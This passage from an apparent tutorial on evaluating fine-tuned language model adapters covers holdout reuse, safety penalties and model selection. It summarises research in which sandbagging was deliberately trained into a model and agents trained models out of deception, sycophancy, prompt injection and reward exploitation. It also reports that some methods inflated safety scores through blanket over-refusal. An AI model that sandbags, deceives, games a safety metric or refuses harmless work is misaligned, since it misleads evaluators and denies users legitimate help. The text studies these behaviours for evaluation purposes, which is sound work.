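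Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of emergent misalignment. They explain that it mainly affects answers to harmless questions. The 200 harmful requests in the running example could miss it for the same reason, so the developer should also read answers to ordinary questions outside mathematics. Inspecting the adapter's weights is not a reliable substitute. The direction of the weight changes turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but Rao and colleagues saw no similar turn in later phases, and such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

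### Penalising changes from the base model

A developer can try to prevent side effects by adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. Azarbal and colleagues tested this and other methods, always with less than a quarter as much data as they used for the task. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm within medicine. The harmful advice stood in for any behaviour a developer wants in only one context. They used about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to protect the rest of the model's behaviour.

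With these examples mixed into its training data, the model learned to behave well on similar prompts but not more generally, which Azarbal and colleagues describe as a form of Goodhart's law. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task.

A penalty for moving away from the base model worked better than the more sophisticated methods they tried. It uses the KL divergence, introduced earlier as a measure of how far a model's answer probabilities have moved:

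total loss = task loss + λ × average KL(base, adapted)

The average covers only the prompts that protect good behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a penalty of this form and argues that it carries more information than ordinary training on refusals. Ordinary training rewards one particular refusal text, while the penalty compares the probabilities of every possible next token.

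For a prompt with two possible openings, a refusal with probability p under the base model and q under the adapted one, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 0.97 and q falls to 0.91, the KL divergence is 0.03. If q falls to 0.50, it is 0.56, about 19 times as much. A weak penalty may therefore prevent a collapse in refusals but still allow the six-point fall in the running example.

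In both of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments with the penalty, better alignment generally came with worse performance on the task, although longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off. The developer in the running example might recover most of the lost refusals but see the benchmark score drop to 68%, and would then reject the safer adapter if choosing by benchmark score alone.

The choice of protective prompts also matters. In the greatest-common-divisor experiment, examples of the model correcting wrong claims about capital cities did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors; only examples about divisors did. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of methods in this experiment is uncertain.

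A fix can also cover fewer situations than it appears to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes evidence that mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, can hide emergent misalignment so that it returns only in certain contexts. The developer should therefore test the model with harmful requests that look like the training data, for example a dangerous chemistry question written as a school word problem.

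### General ability and interpolation

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much general ability models lose when trained on mathematics. Its mathematics score averages three tests, and its general score averages tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. The table shows changes in percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training method | Mathematics | General tests |
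|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 |
| Worked solutions, LoRA rank 4 | +7.0 | −5.3 |
| Worked solutions, LoRA rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| Worked solutions, LoRA rank 16 | +9.6 | −12.1 |
| Worked solutions, LoRA rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 |
| Worked solutions, orthogonal fine-tuning | +11.6 | −2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA rank 8 | +10.8 | +1.3 |

A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would choose full fine-tuning. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which restricts how training can transform the weights, raises the mathematics score by 3.7 points less but lowers the general score by about 10 points less. At rank 8, reinforcement learning improved mathematics more than training on worked solutions did, without lowering the general score. The drop in general score did not grow steadily with rank, so choosing a low rank does not reliably limit it. On a 3-billion-parameter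 Llama model, training on worked solutions with LoRA lowered both the mathematics and general scores at all four ranks.

LoRA doesn't always do this much damage. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA, even at rank one, made reasoning models safer and largely preserved their scores in mathematics, science and programming.

Interpolation lets a developer adjust the trade-off after training. The developer multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number α between 0 and 1, so that a layer's output becomes

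Wx + αBAx

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the full adapter. Huang and colleagues found that intermediate values often gave a better trade-off than either end, and that finished adapters consistently went past the best point.

This only helps if the gain and the damage vary differently with α. Suppose that in the running example the benchmark score rises by 8(2α − α²) points and the refusal rate falls by 6α² points. At α = 0.5, the adapter keeps 6 of its 8 benchmark points, and the refusal rate falls by 1.5 points instead of 6. The benchmark score is then 68% and the refusal rate 95.5%. If both changes were proportional to α, halving α would halve both.

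The developer can try three values of α without further training, but if they use the 200 harmful requests to choose a value, they need new harmful requests to measure the final refusal rate.

### Overfitting a safety metric

A safety score can mislead in the same way as a mathematics score once developers train or select for it. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose a standard of evidence for one type of claim, that a change to a fine-tuning recipe makes a model behave more consistently between tests and ordinary use. Their main example is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on questions that look like an evaluation. They use rank-16 LoRA to train this behaviour into Gemma-2-2B and measure

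gap = accuracy in ordinary use − accuracy under evaluation

A recipe "passes" if it reduces the gap and meets four conditions. The reduction must be statistically reliable and must appear on questions about new subjects. The change in the weights must match how the recipe is claimed to work, and a similar reduction must appear on a second task, usually sycophancy.

To check whether the recipe works by the claimed mechanism, Konrad and colleagues compare how far the weights move in two directions, one that installs the unwanted gap and one that improves task performance. A ratio of at least 0.6 between the two distances indicates that the recipe shrinks weight changes in general, while a lower ratio indicates that it specifically opposes the unwanted behaviour.

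None of the 46 audited cases passed all four checks. This is weaker evidence against the recipes than it appears, because most cases lacked the data for at least one check, and several were baselines with no defence. Only 14 cases had usable results on statistical reliability. Three passed that check, but they were runs of one recipe with different seeds, and all three failed on new subjects.

That recipe, AC-AdamW, changes the standard AdamW training algorithm to penalise changes to 50 influential neurons. SafeLoRA, the only case with results for all four checks, adjusts an adapter after training. It estimates a safe direction from the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety training, then projects adapter updates onto that direction if they stray too far from it.

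| Check | AC-AdamW, first seed | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reduction (95% interval) | Pass: 15.6 points (4.6 to 27.3) | Fail: 5.0 points (−6.3 to 16.0) |
| Reduction on 300 new questions | Fail: 5.2 points, needed 7.4 | Fail: 2.7 points, needed 4.1 |
| Claimed way of working | Pass: ratio 0.94, as claimed | Fail: ratio 0.89 |
| Similar reduction on second task | Could not be assessed | Fail: 30.0 points against 2.7 |

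AC-AdamW came closest to passing, but its accuracy in ordinary use fell from 52.9% to 41.0%. This fall accounted for 11.9 points of the 15.6-point reduction in the gap, and better accuracy under evaluation for only 3.7, so most of the improvement on the metric came from making the model worse. Konrad and colleagues report the loss of accuracy as a drawback, but their test for passing does not take it into account.

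A variant of this recipe overfitted even more clearly, reducing the gap to zero on the training questions but leaving it at 37.7 points on held-out questions.

SafeLoRA failed all four checks. It failed the transfer check, which requires similar reductions on both tasks, because it reduced the gap far more on the second task than on the first. It fails the check on its claimed way of working only if it is classified as a method that specifically opposes the unwanted behaviour. Under a looser classification, it passes that check and fails the other three. Konrad and colleagues say the result is not a verdict on SafeLoRA in general.

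The main evidence comes from one 2-billion-parameter model, with only brief checks on three others. No real recipe has met the standard yet. Only an artificial record made to test the software has passed, so nobody knows how reliably a defence that works would pass.

### Automated fixes and tests outside the metric

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents safety benchmarks to optimise and then tested the results outside those benchmarks. Teams of five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The agents had up to 48 hours for each fault and received scores on three to five benchmarks, without seeing the test items.

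For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of typically 150 or more attempts.

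The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues used this hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it became a selection set. They kept a separate final test, Petri, in which a language model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model for up to five turns. The selected methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has would affect all the Petri audits.

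The results were much worse when agents optimised for only one benchmark. On a test of prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement. On two related tests, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams of eight agents, each optimising for a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change was close to zero on the tests they had not optimised for.

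Some methods raised their benchmark scores by refusing almost everything. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal achieved 95.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* similarly reports that training only on refusals led to blanket refusal in five models. When trained on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, the models refused 90% to 93% of unsafe prompts, but still refused 14% to 23% of harmless ones. The developer in the running example should therefore also test harmless requests, such as a probability problem about poisonous mushrooms.

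Chen and colleagues found that most of the improvement on Petri had appeared by the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7 (lower is safer). For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. They audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so they present this only as a hint that further optimisation brings smaller gains.

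Every winning method also passed a check on general ability, but the check could detect only large losses. It rejected a method only if the method's 95% interval lay entirely below the base model's, which with 200 items requires a fall of about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000. The ten results are not fully independent, since they use the same prompts and some share a base model, but together they are strong evidence of a loss that no single check detected.

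Comparing the two models item by item can detect smaller drops in score. If they disagree on 40 of 200 items, a drop of about 6 points is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, similarly warns that optimisation in automated alignment research may concentrate errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

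### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose the developer retrains the adapter with a penalty, and the new version refuses all of 200 new harmful requests. This does not show that it always refuses. If it fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result:

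p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an adapter has no failures in 200 harmful requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5%, so it could still fail on 150 of 10,000 such requests. A single failure in 200 raises the limit to about 2.4%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and an average can hide a weakness in one category. SORRY-Bench, one of the sets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, has 440 requests covering 44 kinds of risk, about ten for each. A model that refuses all 440 probably has an overall failure rate below 0.7%, but its ten refusals in any one category are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% there.

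Rewording the same requests adds less information than writing new ones. Konrad and colleagues asked each of their 48 questions in 20 ways, and treating the answers as independent would have made their intervals about half as wide as they should be. The developer could make the same mistake by writing 20 harmful requests in ten wordings each and treating the 200 results as independent.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence when many checkpoints are tested. If each of 20 checkpoints fails on 1.5% of requests, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes 200 requests without a failure.

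Small changes from the base model are also hard to detect. The fall from 97% to 91% was clear with 200 requests, but a fall from 97% to 96% would not be. If the base model and the adapter disagreed on 3% of requests, the developer would need to test about 1,200 requests for a one-point fall to be twice its standard error.

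## Using the same held-out test many times

Suppose the developer in the running example writes 500 new problems and keeps them as a final test set. The chosen adapter scores 66%, lower than the developer hoped. The developer adds training examples on fractions, trains again and tests the new adapter on the same 500 problems. The new adapter scores 68%, so the developer keeps it and starts work on ratios.

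Although none of the test problems has entered the training data, the developer has used the scores to decide what to train and which adapter to keep. The 500 problems are therefore now a selection set, and the 68% score includes any luck that helped the new adapter win. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. It differs from picking the best checkpoint from a finished pool, where every candidate exists before anyone sees a score.

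Using new problems for every test would avoid the difficulty, but good problems are expensive. If the developer instead split the 500 problems into 20 sets of 25 and used each set once, every score would have a standard error of 9.2 percentage points.

### How wrong the score could be

For one adapter that the developer fixes before the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. It holds whatever the adapter's true accuracy:

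chance of an error larger than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²N)

With k adapters, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2N))

which is 8.2 points for 20 adapters and 500 problems.

Now suppose the developer builds the adapters one at a time, and after each test learns only whether the new one beat the best so far. Each answer can send the developer in either of two directions. There is one possible first adapter, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on, which makes 1,048,575 possible adapters over 20 tests. The developer builds only 20 of them, but nobody can know in advance which 20, so the bound has to cover them all. Gallego proves a bound of this kind for k yes-or-no answers:

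ε = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/0.05)) / (2N))

For 20 test results and 500 problems, the bound is 13.2 points. It covers only scores that are too high, which are the ones that matter here. If the developer sees the exact number of problems solved each time, each test has 501 possible results instead of two, and the bound rises to 36 points.

| Use of the 500 problems | Error in points |
|---|---|
| One adapter, standard error | 2.0 |
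| Best of 20 equally good checkpoints, average exaggeration | 1.7 |
| One adapter fixed in advance, 95% bound | 6.1 |
| 20 adapters fixed in advance, 95% bound | 8.2 |
| 20 adaptive yes-or-no answers, 95% bound | 13.2 |
| 20 adaptive exact scores, 95% bound | 36 |

The bounds are much larger than the typical errors because they have to hold for any developer, including one who uses the answers in the most damaging way. They also don't account for the correlation between similar adapters' errors.

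### What it takes to get close to the worst case

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no ability at the task. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each sheet kept is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 500 yes-or-no questions, the best of 200 random sheets would score about 56% and the combined sheet about 64%, but both would score 50% on new questions.

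Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect without anyone attacking the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst kept the variables that correlated strongly enough with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%, because the analyst had used those examples both to check the variables and to test the classifier.

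A developer who compares a few training recipes does nothing like this. The gradient-free search described earlier comes closer, because it adds up many small changes, some of which will have helped only on the problems in that test.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the developer and the held-out test. The original version compares results on the training data with results on the held-out data. Adapters can memorise their training problems, so the training score would be a poor guide here, but the proof works with any other first estimate. The developer could use the score on the 300 validation problems:

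1. Score the adapter on the validation problems and on the held-out problems.
2. Check whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, report the validation score.
4. If they do, report the held-out score with random noise added, and reduce a fixed budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

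Suppose an adapter scores 71% on the validation problems and 69% on the held-out ones. Thresholdout reports 71%, so the developer learns only that the held-out score is close to 71%. If the next adapter scores 78% and 70%, the developer might see 70.4%, and the budget falls by one.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every answer is within a chosen distance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of held-out examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a large test could answer an enormous number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the variables did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

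The guarantee requires far more problems than most benchmarks have. For 20 adapters, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 million held-out problems. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use, and chose much looser ones for their simulation. A developer who also uses looser settings loses the guarantee, though the procedure is still sensible.

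When the tests are small, chance differences between the two scores also use up the budget. With 300 validation problems and 500 held-out ones, the scores differ by more than 4 points about 23% of the time, even for an adapter that has overfitted to neither set. If one set happens to be harder, most of the adapters will show the same difference, and the budget will soon run out.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which reports only whether an adapter passes or fails a check and stops after a set number of failures. If the developer allows 20 tests but stops at the second failure, the bound must cover only 210 possible adapters instead of about a million. For 500 problems, the bound then falls from 13 points to about 9, without added noise.

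### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits the test items into two parts. During a competition, a public leaderboard shows each entry's score on one part, and afterwards a private leaderboard ranks the entries by their scores on the other. The private part protects the final ranking, but entrants can overfit to the public part.

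The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score on the public leaderboard only if it beats the entrant's best published score by at least a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, so the entrant can't tell whether the new entry was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

In a version that needs no fixed margin, a new entry must beat the published one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In the running example, that is about 1.3 points, so an adapter must score above about 69.3% to replace a published score of 68.0%. Blum and Hardt call this significance test heuristic, because the usual theory assumes that the entry does not depend on earlier results.

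Their main theorem concerns the fixed margin and places no limit on the number of entries. It guarantees that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best entry so far, with an error that grows roughly as

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k entries and n test items. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-sheet attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n), which is much faster in k. The theorem avoids a known obstacle to accurate answers under heavy reuse by promising less, since it covers only the best entry.

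Like Thresholdout's, the Ladder's guarantee is weak on a benchmark of ordinary size. With 20 entries and 500 problems, it allows an error of about 39 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 240,000 problems, whereas 20 plain yes-or-no answers need only about 3,500 problems under Gallego's bound. The Ladder does better than yes-or-no answers only after roughly 3,000 entries, so it is more useful for a public competition than for one developer with a few adapters.

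Two later papers found further weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the required number of test items grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder also doesn't remove the ordinary luck of selection, which for the best of 20 checkpoints is larger than the 1.3-point margin.

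Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real entries from a competition to predict photo quality. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard because the entrants had hardly overfitted. The Ladder did no damage, but the result also suggests why organisers have had little reason to adopt it.

### Evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. Overfitting to the public items should have made the private scores lower, but the two scores agreed closely in most competitions. The top entries showed more signs of overfitting, though the effects were typically less than 1 point of accuracy.

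Most of the exceptions had another explanation. In a competition on brain recordings, the organisers split the data by person instead of at random, so the public and private items were different in kind. Other exceptions had very small tests, including one with 209 public and 209 private items. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally rise together over a competition, though with considerable variation.

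Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on test reuse make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limits how often entrants can submit. The photo competition had about nine entries per team. Little overfitting under those conditions doesn't mean the limits are unnecessary.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They collected new images by following the original procedures as closely as possible, then tested old and recent models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

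A fall that large looks like overfitting, but it can have three causes:

fall in score = effect of reuse + difference in difficulty + sampling error

The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, which makes sampling error too small to matter. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if reuse were responsible, because researchers had built them after many more rounds of testing. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The models also stayed in nearly the same order. Using only the easiest new images almost restored the original ImageNet accuracies, so Recht and colleagues attribute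 the fall mainly to the new images being harder.

The larger gains on the new images are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem, because scores near 100% leave little room to improve. The best CIFAR-10 model's odds of a correct answer are 10 times the older method's on the old images and 8 times on the new ones, so there could be some overfitting. The stable ranking is more convincing evidence, and it matters most to someone choosing between models.

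Several things probably kept the harm small. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. In the photo competition, the top 50 entries also made mostly the same mistakes, which limits how far luck can separate them. These tests were often large too, and with 10,000 items, the worst case for 20 yes-or-no answers is 3 points instead of 13.

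### Does this hold for language models?

A developer who compares a few similar adapters on 500 hidden problems is much like a Kaggle entrant, but with a smaller test than most of Kaggle's. In Chang and colleagues' split-half experiment, even a single selection with no repeated feedback exaggerated the gain by more than the effects Roelofs and colleagues consider typical.

Reading failed test items between rounds of training is also common, and it has no parallel in the Kaggle data. Many language model benchmarks publish their answers, so a developer or an AI agent can study every item the model got wrong, which reveals much more than a score does. The Kaggle and ImageNet results are therefore a reason not to worry about a handful of comparisons, but they give little reason to trust an automated search that runs for hundreds of rounds.

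The best-known criticism of a language model leaderboard is more about selection than about reusing fixed test items. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. They reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best, and they counted 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would be expected to score about 2 standard errors above the average by luck. The platform's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that other developers could also submit more versions. New votes on the released version would correct for luck, but they would not remove an advantage gained from answers that please voters without being more accurate.

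### An adapter competition with a private leaderboard

The NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, held on Kaggle in 2026, is a closer match to the running example. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, it attracted more than 5,000 active participants in 4,000 teams. They could submit only LoRA adapters of rank 32 or lower for the same 30-billion-parameter model. Each adapted model had to infer a puzzle's hidden rule and give the answer within a length limit. Every entry ran on the same type of hardware, and a private leaderboard decided the winners.

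One entrant, Yurnero, came second on the public leaderboard and sixth on the private one. NVIDIA gives the ranks but not the scores, so the drop could reflect overfitting or just noise. Roelofs and colleagues warn that when many entries have nearly the same score, small random differences can change their ranks a lot. Yurnero's approach was also fairly careful, combining separate validation with checks of the public results for each type of puzzle.

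One participant in this competition reported that scores could move by a few points between repeated submissions. An entrant could exploit this noise by submitting one adapter several times and keeping the best public score. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. The private leaderboard is a good defence against this, as long as the entrant can't choose which private score to keep.

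Private items offer less protection against benchmark-specific gains. Many of the strongest teams identified the puzzle families and built solvers to generate training examples for each. The winning team gave its model a catalogue of patterns for cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. These adapters may have learned useful methods of reasoning, but if the private puzzles came from the same families as the public ones, a high private score would show only that the methods work on new puzzles of those kinds.

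### Choosing the tested tasks at random

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, address this problem by hiding which kinds of task the test will cover. They model evaluation as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that is good at everything people need, and a developer, who wants a high score. The developer has no reason to work on anything outside a fixed set of tasks that the evaluator has announced, but if the evaluator draws one task at random from a private list, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might be on it.

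In the running example, the developer might write separate tests for fractions, ratios, geometry, pupils' mistakes and harmful requests, and pay a contractor to train the adapter. A contractor who knows that the developer will use only the ratios test can neglect the other four areas, but neglecting any area is a risk if the contractor doesn't know which of the five tests the developer will use.

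This works only as well as the contractor's guesses about the test match what pupils need. Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss is at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the real importance of the tasks. If two tasks matter equally but the contractor expects them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, TV is 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.4B. A contractor who has never thought of testing for harmful requests won't prepare for them, however random the draw.

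Repetition weakens the method, because each round shows the developer more of the list. Testing k tasks per round makes the score less noisy, but after t rounds the bound on the loss has grown to

4B × kt / (kt + total number of tasks)

The loss can never exceed B, so this bound stops being informative once the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches a third of the total. With 400 tasks in total, that takes 34 rounds if the evaluator tests four tasks per round, and five rounds if it tests 32. The evaluator can recover by finding neglected kinds of task and adding them to the list. New items of the same kinds would prevent memorisation, but the developer would still know which kinds to specialise in.

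Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They used the results of 48 models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to estimate eight underlying skills. They gave the evaluator a list that covered only four of these. When the list stayed the same, the loss from specialisation kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept correcting gaps in the list, the loss peaked and then fell.

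No real developer took part, and the simulated one could move effort freely between skills. Keeping the list up to date may also be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Random private tests also make results harder for outsiders to check. They work better when the developer hires someone else to train the adapter than when the developer trains it alone, because a developer who wrote the whole list already knows what is on it.

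## Making the final choice and reporting it

After the benchmark run and the early safety tests, the developer in the running example has several kinds of result for each checkpoint. The table shows three of the 20 candidates and the base model. The last column gives the average KL divergence from the base model's answers on 200 ordinary prompts, so a higher figure means training changed the model more.

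| Model | Benchmark score | Harmful requests refused | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.0% | 97% | 0 |
| Run 2, last checkpoint | 70.0% | 91% | 0.30 |
| Run 4, last checkpoint | 69.2% | 95% | 0.14 |
| Run 1, third checkpoint | 68.2% | 96% | 0.06 |

### Weighted totals

The developer could combine the results into one number:

total = (1 − w) × benchmark score + w × refusal rate

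Run 2 wins if w is below 17%, Run 4 wins if it is between 17% and 50%, and Run 1 wins if it is above 50%. A developer who chooses w after seeing the table can therefore justify any of the three.

Fixing w in advance prevents this, but the total can still be overfitted. The best of 20 totals benefits from luck just as the best of 20 benchmark scores does. Further training towards the total will also improve whichever part is easiest to improve. With w at 40%, Run 4 has a total of 79.5. An adapter that refuses anything that sounds dangerous might refuse 100% of harmful requests and score 67% on the benchmark, which would give it a higher total of 80.2. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used also lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another, as long as no score is zero.

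### Minimum requirements

The alternative is to set a minimum for each check and reject any adapter that misses one, as Konrad and colleagues do in their four-part standard. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write the visible part of web applications, an agent completes a core task only if it meets every mandatory criterion and at least 80% of all the task's criteria. The application passes only if it runs and the agent completes every core task in the same attempt. Missing attempts count as zero.

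Minimums stop a high mathematics score from making up for poor refusals, but they also reject good adapters. If a good adapter passes each of four independent checks 90% of the time, it passes all four

0.9⁴ = 0.656

or about 66% of the time. With eight such checks, the figure is 43%. If the checks tend to fail together, the joint pass rate is higher, and for four checks it can be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

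A good adapter can fail a check by chance when the test is small. Suppose the developer requires at least 186 refusals out of 200 harmful requests, or 93%. An adapter that would refuse 95% of all such requests passes about 92% of the time, and one that would refuse 91% still passes about 20% of the time. With 1,000 requests and the same 93% limit, the better adapter passes more than 99% of the time and the worse one about 1%. Adding test items makes the developer less likely to reject a good adapter or accept a bad one, whereas moving the limit reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

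A requirement is stricter when it applies to the confidence limit instead of the observed rate. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026), which concerns automated debugging of AI agents, required in advance that the 95% upper limit on the rate of one type of false admission be below 20%. The system passed because the test found none in 20 components, which puts the upper limit at 13.9%. One false admission would have raised the limit to about 21.6%, so the rule allowed none in a test of 20 components.

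If the developer required 95% confidence that the refusal rate is above 93%, an adapter would pass only if it failed to refuse at most 7 of the 200 requests. An adapter with a true refusal rate of 95% would pass only about 21% of the time, and even the base model, at 97%, would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants this much confidence needs a much larger test.

### Why to freeze the choice before the last checks

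Suppose that a bad adapter has a 5% chance of passing everything. This doesn't require very demanding checks, since an adapter that passes each of four independent checks 47% of the time passes them all 5% of the time. If the developer tests 20 bad adapters and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If the pool has no good adapters, a developer who runs the final checks on all of them still has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the pool has 2 good adapters and 18 bad ones, an average of 1.3 good and 0.9 bad adapters will pass, and the test results alone won't show which are good.

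The developer can avoid this by freezing the choice, which means writing down the checkpoint, test items, scoring code and requirements before running the final checks. The chance of accepting a bad adapter then stays at 5%. If the developer wants a second candidate in reserve, they should write it down too, because testing two bad adapters raises the chance of accepting at least one to almost 10%.

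NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, recommends similar precautions for testing models. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to tune on 70% to 80% of the items and keep the rest unseen for the reported result. It describes mixing the two sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before testing. NAAIMES wrote this guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for an adapter, the number of items left for the final test matters more than their share.

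### The one-standard-error rule

Before freezing the choice, the developer has to pick one checkpoint from the selection results. The one-standard-error rule, proposed by Leo Breiman and colleagues, is one way to do this without relying on tiny differences in score. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes the usual form of the rule as selecting the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the best model's. For an adapter, the developer can instead select the checkpoint within that range that changed the base model least.

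In the running example, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1.3 points, so any checkpoint scoring at least 68.7% counts as tied with Run 2's 70.0%. Run 4's last checkpoint qualifies, and its KL divergence is less than half Run 2's. Run 1's third checkpoint misses the cut-off by half a point. If no other qualifying checkpoint changed the model less, the rule selects Run 4's last checkpoint.

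The result depends on using the standard error of a difference. Using the standard error of a single score, about 2.0 points, would lower the cut-off to 68.0% and select Run 1. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem in nuclear physics, in estimating how many resonances a set of measurements contains. The original rule ignored the correlation between models fitted to the same data and significantly underestimated the number. A version based on differences, with a threshold of one standard error, gave an excellent estimate. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) also says the rule's validity depends on a good estimate of the standard error.

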